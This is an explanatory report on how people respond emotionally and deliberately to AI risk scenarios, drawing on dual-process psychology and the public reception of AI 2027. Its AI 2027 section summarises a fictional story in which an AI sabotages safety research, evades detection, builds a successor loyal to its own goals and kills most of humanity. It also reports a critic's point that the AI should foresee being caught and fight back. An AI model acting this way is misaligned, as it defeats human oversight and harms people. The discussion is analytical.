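# How audiences respond to AI risk scenarios: emotional reaction and deliberate reasoning

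## What are AI risk scenarios, and what counts as an emotional or a reasoned response?

An AI risk scenario describes a sequence of future events in which artificial intelligence causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid or the permanent loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Researchers and campaigners write scenarios for the public, and governments and companies use them in planning. The writers usually hope that readers will think harder about a future that has no precedent. Critics suspect that readers mostly become frightened or dismissive, without thinking much. Psychologists have studied parts of this question for decades, but often with climate change or disease as the subject, and only a few experiments deal with AI itself.

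### Scenarios, forecasts, arguments and warnings

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it covered both the plot and the backstage instructions for a performance. Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist who wrote about nuclear war, borrowed it from Hollywood, reportedly because he liked its emphasis on making a story rather than a forecast. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events". In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected 77 definitions from the literature on scenario planning and built a composite from the most common words. They define a scenario as a story about a possible and internally consistent future, shaped by forces largely outside its users' control, that belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives.

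Some of the best-known AI scenarios don't meet that last condition because they come singly. The condition is also the weakest part of the composite definition, since words about sets and differences made up about a fifth of the vocabulary that Spaniol and Rowland analysed, against 45% for words about the future and outside events. A lone story still counts as a scenario under most definitions, but its readers have no alternative to compare it with.

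A forecast is a claim about how likely something is. The futurist Erich Jantsch defined forecasting in 1967 as a probabilistic statement about the future, made with relatively high confidence (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*). "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century" is a forecast. A scenario describes a chain of events, each causing the next, and is judged by whether that chain is coherent. A reader can find a scenario coherent and still give it a probability of 2%. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, similarly distinguishes prediction, which aims at the likely outcome, from foresight, which explores a range of outcomes, including unexpected and desirable ones.

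In practice the two mix, as in *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 story about AI systems that outgrow human control. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told the Lawfare podcast that it was a "scenario forecast", one of many possible futures but the one that seemed most likely to its authors. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, because other team members expected slower progress.

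One common argument about AI has three premises: companies will build systems more capable than people, nobody knows how to give such systems reliable goals, and a capable system with bad goals would be hard to stop. The conclusion is that building such a system is dangerous. A critic can reject the second premise without disputing any particular event. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks debates about AI risk into arguments like this, including one from three speakers that safety failures would be irreversible and allow no second chance. Most scenarios rest on an unstated argument, so readers can reasonably judge a scenario by the case it makes. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* does this and finds the case for AI safety weak.

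A warning headline can leave out events, probabilities and reasons. The best-known example is a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Someone can agree with this priority without having any idea how AI would cause extinction.

### The forms a scenario takes

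*AI 2027* is a single detailed story. A set of alternative futures presents several stories side by side, as the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has done for advanced AI. A survey vignette is shorter, often a few sentences about one system and one failure. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used 24 of these. Participants mostly named societal and cultural risks before seeing the vignettes, and also named informational, financial and physical ones while working through them. In a role-play, participants take parts, such as the head of an AI laboratory and the defence minister of a rival state, and their decisions determine what happens next. Armies have long role-played possible wars, and *AI 2027* compares its own effort to the US military's gaming of a conflict over Taiwan.

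Some formats fall between these. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI system to write a story about their own lives if some future event happened, so each participant was both author and reader.

A scenario exercise is an organised activity in which people read, build, discuss or act out one or more scenarios. Someone who reads *AI 2027* alone has encountered a scenario but has not taken part in an exercise. Exercises have very different purposes, and one that fails at one purpose may do well at another. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI. The aims included anticipating threats, gathering the needs of people a technology will affect, and provoking ethical reflection.

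### Speed and emotion are separate questions

People who ask whether a scenario provokes an "emotional or deliberate" response are asking both whether the response was quick or slow and whether feeling played much part in it.

Psychologists use the word intuition for quick, low-effort judgement, and deliberation for slower, effortful thinking that draws on working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information in mind. The distinction does not itself make intuition emotional or deliberation unemotional. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) lists the features that researchers commonly attach to each type of thinking, and emotion is not among them. Emotion appears only in an additional list for theories that posit two separate mental systems, where one system has basic emotions and the other has complex emotions.

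Crossing speed with emotion gives four kinds of response to an AI risk scenario:

- **Quick and emotional.** A reader reaches the page on which an AI system releases a pathogen, and feels sudden dread.
- **Quick and unemotional.** A reader sees the word "superintelligence", thinks of a film about killer robots, and closes the tab. This is easy to mistake for reasoning because it is calm.
- **Slow and emotional.** A civil servant cannot shake off a scenario, and over the next month reads the technical literature because it bothers her.
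- **Slow and unemotional.** An analyst lists the story's assumptions about chip supply, automated research and government secrecy, and works out which of them the ending depends on.

The usual opposition between emotion and reason leaves out people like the civil servant, but there is some evidence that they exist. *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale* defines worry as consisting largely of thoughts about future events, and anxiety as a broader state that includes bodily symptoms and lost sleep. In *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, Smith and Leiserowitz (2013) surveyed 1,001 Americans and found that worry was the strongest predictor of support for climate policy. Fear had no additional predictive value once the model included the other emotions. They suggest that worry leads people to seek information and weigh options,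 while intense fear cuts analysis short. That may be right, but they measured self-reported feelings at one moment and did not observe how people reasoned.

*Information Seeking and Processing during the Outbreak of COVID-19 in Taiwan* links fear to careful, systematic processing and anger to reliance on mental shortcuts. Both are negative emotions, so a study that records only how bad a scenario made people feel would miss this difference. Feeling and reasoning also appear together in discussions of AI. The chatbot users' posts in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) contain both comparisons between humans and the more intelligent entities they might create, and expressions of anxiety and hopelessness.

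None of the four responses is correct by definition. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that intuition always produces errors and deliberation always produces right answers. A reader can be right to dismiss a badly constructed scenario quickly, and an analyst can spend a week deliberating only to defend a first impression. A reader may also have several of these responses in one evening, and a questionnaire given at the end would then measure a mixture of them.

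### What studies measure

Researchers rarely observe a response directly. They ask questions or set tasks, and the answers fall into six groups.

| Outcome | Typical measure | What a change leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Ratings of fear, worry or hope, or of how close the risk feels | Whether the person thinks the event likelier, or wants anything done |
| Probability estimate | "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction?" | Why the number moved |
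| Confidence | "How sure are you of that answer?" | Whether the answer got any better |
| Policy support | Agreement with a law, budget or priority | Whether the person would bear a cost for it |
| Action | Sharing, donating, working at a tedious task | Whether any understanding lay behind it |
| Mode of thinking | Response times, reasons given, a rapid first answer compared with a considered second one | Whether the conclusion is right |

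The same intervention can affect these outcomes differently. In the largest demonstration of this, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Material that induced negative emotion increased willingness to share information on social media the most, by 12.1%. The largest gain in policy support, 2.6%, came from writing a letter to a member of a future generation. No intervention increased work on a dull number-screening task that paid for real trees, and the negative-emotion material appeared to reduce it. Emotion may not have caused that reduction, because the interventions that lowered tree planting also took the longest, and tired participants had less time to give. Still, measuring only sharing would have made negative emotion look much more effective than it did across all the outcomes.

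Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar gap between feelings about a risk and policy attitudes. In two experiments, co-writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert-written one did, and by almost the same amount (0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for attacks on satellites). But policy attitudes moved by 0.16 in the first experiment and 0.54 in the second. Part of that difference could come from the questionnaire, since the researchers replaced two attitude questions with seven more sensitive ones between the experiments.

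A scenario can also leave people's sense of its likelihood unchanged. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), another climate experiment, the letters had no clear effect on how likely readers thought the undesirable future was. People's feelings about a future and their sense of its likelihood were still each associated with policy support.

The probability estimate deserves particular suspicion because it looks like the product of reasoning. For example, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate of the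 chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The audience heard plenty of arguments, and a good one could have caused that rise, but so could fear. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* reviews research in which fearful people gave higher risk estimates, even when something unrelated had caused their fear. Some attendees may instead have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that anonymous polling reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it.

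Researchers call this last problem an experimenter demand effect, meaning that participants change their answers to please the researcher by confirming the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, looked for it in studies with more than 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are robust to it. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with it. These findings may not apply to the Harvard event, which had no comparison group and where attendees answered the same questions again straight after hearing the speaker.

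Confidence at the event also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but people can also feel more confident when they are frightened.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe AI risks while others read different material, and everyone answered questions before and after. Researchers can use this comparison to link a change of view to the packet, but not to determine whether readers weighed the articles or only responded to their emotional tone.

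### The dispute over vividness

One argument for vivid scenarios is that they can stand in for experience people don't have. People who have lived through extreme weather believe more strongly in climate change. But Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that nobody can live through every consequence that should inform their views, and that by the time some consequences arrive, it is too late to prevent them. A catastrophe caused by AI would be an extreme case. Barnett and colleagues add that stories make complex technology tangible enough for laypeople to form a judgement about it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give two reasons that have little to do with readers' feelings. Writing out the whole picture made them notice questions they had missed, and concrete predictions let others check years later who was right.

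Others worry that people can mistake a future that feels real for one that someone has examined. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, complains that it remains unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories, and that their builders neglect forecasting. Someone also has to choose which future to make vivid, which is why the foresight scholar Cynthia Selin, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, calls scenarios "always selective and political". *Why They Disagree* includes the objections that fiction has conditioned people to fear AI and that talk of a speculative uprising draws attention away from harms already happening.

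Kokotajlo accepts part of this criticism. He told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its authors are not trying to represent reality, but that *AI 2027* is different because it is based on research and extrapolated trends. That is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but a weaker answer to the worry about readers, because a careless story can be just as gripping as a careful one and few readers will read the research behind either.

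The two camps could agree that stories move people and still disagree about whether the emotion helps them judge a risk. Vividness helps if feeling the risk prompts readers to check the scenario's assumptions, but not if they let the feeling replace that checking. Smith and Leiserowitz hope for a middle level of emotion through "worry appeals", messages strong enough to hold attention but mild enough to leave people able to think. Their evidence that such a level exists is correlational and comes from climate change.

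## How did readers respond to AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. According to Kokotajlo and his co-authors, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

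### A story with two endings

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and by early 2027 those systems are close to doing all its coding. China steals OpenBrain's best model and narrows the American lead. Each generation of AI helps build a better one, and by December 2027 the newest is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

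If the committee races on, the AI builds a successor loyal to its own goals, spreads through government and industry, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and humans keep control, though a lead of a few months leaves them little time to make sure of that. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team added the hopeful ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months wasn't enough, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

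AI 2027 has supporting forecasts on computing power, security, the AI's goals, when coding will be automated and how fast progress will be after that. The computing figures went directly into the story, but the team finished the date and speed forecasts late, when changing the story's timeline would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the date and speed forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used one in the story that they thought was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

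Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. But Lifland told AXRP that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish reading it. He made a similar point at launch in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025): "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." So they wanted readers to feel the risk as well as check the details.

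### The dates moved twice

The title *AI 2027* refers to the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of human-level AI, but many readers took it as a firmer prediction. A forecaster's median, the date by which they see a 50% chance of arrival, can be some years later than their most likely year because the remaining probability is spread over decades. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

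The forecasts reversed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They meant AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. That would put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had to rely heavily on evidence that Anthropic supplied, much of it redacted or based on staff estimates.

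Other measures had lagged behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in August. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of software work had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

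Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) summarises the magazine's own check of the forecast in December 2026. The table combines the magazine's findings with the authors' August grading.

| In the story by the end of 2026 | In reality by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is a strong coder and hacker | Largely correct; hacking may be ahead |
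| The leading company earns $35 billion in the year | Anthropic had nearly reached that by October |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, in August |
| China merges its AI projects into a national effort | No sign of it in August |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers | Doubtful, in the authors' view |
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | It did not |
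| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | No such protest, though measures against data centres did well in the midterm elections |

AI 2027's predictions about AI have held up better than its predictions about people. The authors say their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI, although they now doubt that they chose a good survey to measure this.

### Who left a record

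No published survey or experiment seems to have compared people given *AI 2027*, or a video based on it, with people given something else. The evidence consists of public reactions, mostly from people who already had a professional or personal interest in AI. It leaves out readers who quit after two paragraphs without commenting and those who lost sleep over the story but told nobody. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to know whether the story made its careful critics think carefully, since many of them would have done the same with a table of numbers. The reactions show that certain responses occur, but they provide almost no evidence of how common each one is.

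### Criticisms, corrections and bets

Some readers criticized the forecasting model in detail. One version extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. Peter Johnson pointed out that this made the curve so steep that the starting point hardly mattered, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach human-level AI within a few years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admitted that their implementation was "quick-and-dirty". They still thought the accelerating trend was a real possibility, and said a second model had influenced them more.

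A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a longer critique, with code, and gave the authors a chance to respond. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised it as a model of how to disagree. The authors conceded that a graph they had circulated did not represent their model's typical output, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. Lifland, one of the authors, told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's technical points but almost none of the argument against making such forecasts at all. In one of the best-documented changes of mind about AI 2027, he moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

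Steve Newman criticized how quickly AI advances in AI 2027. He called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process you can't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. AI 2027 estimates that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, but has it happen in about one with that help, which requires a speed-up of roughly 250 times. If even 1% of the work stayed at human speed, the whole could never go more than 100 times faster, and Newman expected at least one such bottleneck. Its authors endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that no task would stay at human speed once AI was better than the best human at every research task. In his view, the serious constraint is the computing power needed for experiments, which Newman had mostly left out.

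Wei Dai objected that the story doesn't explain why OpenBrain's AI, which knows how the company detects misbehavior, fails to anticipate being caught and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it before publication but left the story unchanged, partly because the AI might be brilliant at research but bad at corporate politics.

Some careful critics of the scenario still accepted its conclusion. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), doubted that one company would lead so clearly, that China would fall behind and that the public would take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. But he agreed that humanity might effectively be dead within six years, and expected most of the loss of control in 2028. His essay opened with his annoyance at coverage that buried this prediction, and went on to analyze the scenario in detail.

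AI 2027 offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. In one by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay everything into the next decade. The authors replied that such shocks were part of the reason their median forecasts were later than 2027. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is about 66%, but a story that follows the most likely course at every step will include none of them. Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by the alternative scenarios and had hoped for more work that built on the original.

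The authors also invited sceptics to bet, and confirmed two bets in the first weeks:

- Diego Basch bet $100, at even odds, that AI would not reach the "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch is the judge.
- Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if the new one is at least as accurate as of April 2028, and otherwise receives $100. The judges will come from a list of three people and the three top AI systems of the day.

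Kulveit's terms make sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning, and the team member who wrote up the bet thought the authors were effectively giving Kulveit money. Bets are unusually good evidence of deliberation, because both sides must say in advance what would prove them wrong. But most of the offers were about whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, and the authors asked for bets about something else.

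### Distress

A climate researcher, commenting on an online posting of the scenario, wrote that there seemed to be good evidence that such scenarios can harm people's mental health. The researcher wanted teams seeking wide publicity to first persuade a group of experts, including critics of short timelines, to vouch for the work's rigour. Respectable groups have also published climate disaster scenarios, but generally after much more outside review.

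One of the authors replied with sympathy but said the main job was to work out what the future might look like and to say so clearly. About a hundred people had commented on the scenario before publication. The author also doubted that approval from sceptics would help, because it might upset readers more by making the scenario harder to dismiss. The author hoped the slowdown ending had helped and asked for other ideas. Someone else in the thread suggested pointing readers to mental health resources.

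The two sides disagreed about what authors owe to frightened readers, but their exchange doesn't show how many readers were frightened. The author's reply implies that some people dismiss the scenario because doing so is comforting. If so, some of the calmest-looking responses are emotional. Research on fear and avoidance has tested that idea on other topics.

Milder feelings, such as recognition, are easier to find. One subscriber commented that the scenario "hit exactly where my head's been at" for two years, and had shared it with a number of people for that reason. The same comment raised the sensible question of what the scenario meant for Europe, which has few leading AI companies of its own.

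### Dismissals

In the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, one reader wrote that their first thought on finishing the story was "EA enters its Heaven's Gate chapter lol." EA is effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety research, and Heaven's Gate was a cult whose members killed themselves in 1997. This is a clear case of intuition, because the reaction is based on what the authors resemble and doesn't address anything they predicted.

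Other dismissals are harder to classify, because a short, scornful remark can follow a good deal of thought. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". But Marcus also granted that the scenario raises some valid concerns, according to The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, and one of the scenario's authors says Marcus had read a draft and liked it, so his line may not be the reflex it sounds like.

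The blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) likewise calls the story an unlikely "sci-fi worst-case scenario", but finds each of its parts plausible. Its writer tells critics of the timeline that they can add 20 years if they like, and asks whether that makes anyone feel much better. Yet the post's summary puts the extinction in "the mid 2030s" instead of 2030 and leaves out the slowdown ending. At least one thoughtful reader therefore came away with a single future, although the second ending was supposed to prevent that impression.

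### Small probabilities and a missed date

*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if the world in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. In the surrounding discussion, one participant argued that most people can't respond sensibly to a 10% chance of catastrophe. They either dismiss it as "it's not going to happen" because 10% is small, or treat it as certain because the outcome is so serious. A vivid scenario would then move them from expecting nothing to expecting this one story by default. Once the date had passed, they would either have forgotten the story or hold its failure against every other warning about AI.

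Informed people often give probabilities of this awkward size. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 6%, according to Newsroom America. Nobody has shown that readers of *AI 2027* round such figures up or down, but some journalists did round up. *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a column in the Des Moines newspaper Cityview, presented one of the two endings as the report's prediction. In January 2026 several outlets, including the Irish Examiner in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the authors had postponed the end of the world. These stories compared 2027, previously given as the most likely year, with new figures of a different kind, which made a two- or three-year shift in Kokotajlo's median look larger than it was.

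Kokotajlo responded to the suspicion that he had picked a frightening date for effect by saying he honestly thought the timeline was that short. The authors had noted in a footnote from the start that the medians were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a plainer note to the front page. Lifland conceded to AXRP that the name had drawn more attention to the exact year than the team expected, but he thought many people had rightly come to see fast progress as possible. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, goes further and argues that most people outside AI safety underreact to such forecasts.

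One critic complained that the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo said that the title had not been his first choice and that, in hindsight, *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. Another commenter thought the choice hardly mattered, because nobody would hold the date against the scenario if AI had plainly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and calling it "AI 2029" would not save it if AI hadn't. Both arguments depend on the public being able to tell how far AI has progressed. Most of the scenario's decisive events happen out of public view, and MIT Technology Review warned that its December 2026 check may be the last anyone can make if companies stop releasing their best models.

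## How well does the division between intuition and deliberation hold up?

The reader who compared *AI 2027* to a doomsday cult seems to have reacted by intuition, while the people who bet against it seem to have deliberated. This distinction comes from dual-process theories, which explain judgement by the interplay of intuition and deliberation. In the best-known version, people use deliberation to catch their intuitive mistakes. Recent experiments have undermined part of that version, which changes what to expect from someone reading an AI risk scenario.

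### The standard account

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the standard account, in which people first answer a question by intuition. They may then deliberate and either keep that answer or replace it, but they often don't deliberate because they avoid the effort.

The usual illustration is a puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. According to the standard account, people who answer "5 cents" thought of 10 cents first, noticed the problem and corrected themselves, while those who answer "10 cents" never checked or gave up.

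There is evidence for this. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, acknowledges that people who solve such puzzles tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability. Early experiments also found that people did worse when they had to hurry or memorise something at the same time, which leaves less capacity for deliberation.

De Neys, a psychologist at the French research agency CNRS, disputes the account's assumption that people can reach the logical answer only by deliberating when intuition points to a different one. He calls this assumption exclusivity. If it were true, preventing deliberation should eliminate most correct answers. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) limited deliberation across a wide range of classic reasoning problems, and average accuracy fell only from 62% to 52%. Effects on moral and social choices are also small. In one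 analysis of many experiments on cooperation, limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised the share of cooperative choices by 3.1% on average.

### Asking the same question twice

The two-response method tests exclusivity more directly. Participants see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, usually against a deadline, while holding something else in memory, or both. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like. Researchers compare the two answers to see who changed their mind and in which direction.

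When Bence Bago and De Neys tested people on the bat-and-ball problem this way, those who finished with the right answer had often given it at the start. On the standard account, nearly all of them should have said 10 cents first. Some did correct a wrong first answer, but they were the exception. Other researchers have found the same pattern with several reasoning problems, and studies of moral dilemmas and of sharing money have had similar results.

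Even people who get such problems wrong often seem to sense that something is off. In one problem, people choose a tray to draw a marble from, and they win a prize if the marble is red. The small tray has one red marble in 10, and the large tray has nine in 100. The small tray offers the better chance, but many choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. In studies of this kind, people who choose wrongly tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on a version where the large tray is better. They show this sensitivity even when experimenters make deliberation difficult, although a few studies haven't found it.

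Deliberation still seems to help people explain their answers. Bago and De Neys asked participants to justify both their first answer and the one they gave after thinking. Those who were right the first time often struggled to say why, but could usually do so after thinking. A reader of an AI takeover story might likewise sense at once that the plot doesn't work, but need more time to find the faulty step.

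Judging a news headline is more like judging an AI scenario than solving a puzzle is, because both involve deciding whether a claim about the world is believable. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) found that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. This supports the older view that thinking catches errors. However, nobody can yet check whether a story about 2030 is true, as they can with a headline.

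De Neys concedes that the method has a weakness. No theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation, so a defender of exclusivity can always say that the participants deliberated very quickly. Bago and De Neys made the deadlines shorter and the memory tasks harder, and the results barely changed, but no experiment of this kind can rule out every trace of deliberation.

### What starts people thinking

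The standard account also has a logical problem. If people deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give, they need to know that answer before deliberating. De Neys considers several solutions, including a third mental system that monitors the other two, and argues that each has the same problem or a new one.

In the working model he proposes instead, intuition can produce several answers at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. People deliberate when two of them are close in strength, because the closeness makes them uncertain. He writes the uncertainty, *U*, as

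*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below again.

A reader who has just finished a story in which an AI system takes over the world might hold the intuition "this could happen" with a strength of 0.7 and "this is science fiction" with a strength of 0.6. *U* is then 0.9, and the reader probably starts thinking. For a second reader the strengths are 0.2 and 0.9, so *U* is 0.3 and the reader is less likely to think about the story further. A third reader, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, would be just as certain that the story could happen as the second is that it is fiction, and no more likely to examine it. In this model, readers think hardest when the two intuitions are close in strength, and fear matters only if it changes the strength of an intuition.

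Deliberation then changes the strengths. The torn reader may look for a reason to dismiss the story, remember that its authors have already moved their forecast dates, and feel better. "Science fiction" rises to 0.9, "could happen" falls to 0.3, and *U* drops to 0.4. If that is below the threshold, the reader stops deliberating without having tested the story's main claims. De Neys stresses that people can use deliberation to justify an intuition as well as to correct one. If the reader can't find a justification, the favoured intuition weakens and deliberation may continue.

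De Neys presents the model as a sketch and suggests a possible refinement to how it handles weak intuitions. Under the basic formula, two conflicting intuitions with strengths of 0.1 produce maximum uncertainty (*U*), although few people would bother to resolve such a conflict. He therefore suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for that pair and 0.81 for two intuitions of 0.9. But the change also reduces uncertainty from the maximum to zero when someone has no intuition at all. This matters for AI takeover because many people may never have thought about the subject, and the basic formula predicts that they will think hard about it, while the revised one predicts that they won't think about it at all.

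### Replies to De Neys

In one of the 34 commentaries published with the article, Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist who has also worked with the two-response method, doubts that uncertainty alone explains deliberation. A person facing a hopelessly complicated problem may feel very uncertain and give up without trying. This seems to describe many people asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Pennycook adds that people differ in how willing they are to make the effort and to question their own beliefs, and De Neys agrees that his model needs to account for this.

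Mike Oaksford questions whether two kinds of process are needed to explain the results. Subtracting $1 from $1.10 is a correct first step in solving the bat-and-ball problem, so people who answer "10 cents" may have started the calculation but not finished it. He cites a study in which people who got a second try gave figures below 10 cents, as if they knew their first answer was too high. A first impression of an AI story could also be unfinished reasoning. De Neys replies that his argument doesn't depend on whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree.

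Daphna Oyserman argues that surroundings can also prompt deliberation. In an experiment, she and her colleagues had people rate wedding photographs and then take a short test that included puzzles like the bat and ball. People scored higher if the wedding looked odd, with a cake decorated with cogs and clothes in purple and green. Psychologists have often failed to replicate effects of this kind, so this result is tentative. De Neys accepts the general point that feedback, instructions or surprises can also make people start deliberating.

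In the reply most relevant to AI scenarios, the philosopher Keith Frankish pointed out that people sometimes have no intuition to start from, and De Neys agreed. In De Neys's model, correct intuitions come mostly from practice. Adults have met fractions many times, so they can sense which tray of marbles is better. In an unfamiliar area, where nobody has been able to practise, people still have to deliberate to reach a reasoned answer.

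Readers have intuitions about AI takeovers from films, office politics and using chatbots, but none of them has practised judging real takeovers and learned whether they were right. The evidence that quick answers are often correct therefore gives little reason to trust quick answers about AI takeovers. Forecasters and security researchers may have useful intuitions about parts of a scenario, such as how companies respond to a leak.

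### How people weigh arguments

Researchers studying persuasion had reached some of the same conclusions decades earlier. In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes how a message changes someone's mind. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message's content. People do this when they have both the motivation, for example because the subject affects them, and the ability, which takes time, attention and some knowledge. Otherwise, they rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation or the number of arguments.

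In their commentary, Petty, Wegener and Briñol use the example of giving people either three or nine arguments. If the arguments are strong, nine persuade better than three, whether or not people think about them. If the arguments are weak, nine still work better on people who aren't thinking much, because more arguments seem better. But people who think carefully find nine weak arguments less convincing than three, because they notice more faults.

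A hurried reader of *AI 2027* could trust the story just because it comes with supporting forecasts, while a careful reader could check whether those forecasts support it. Both might then estimate the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and a survey taken that day would show no difference between them. But Petty, Wegener and Briñol report that opinions formed by careful thinking last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more. A researcher could therefore learn something about how each reader reached the estimate by asking again a month later or by presenting a good objection.

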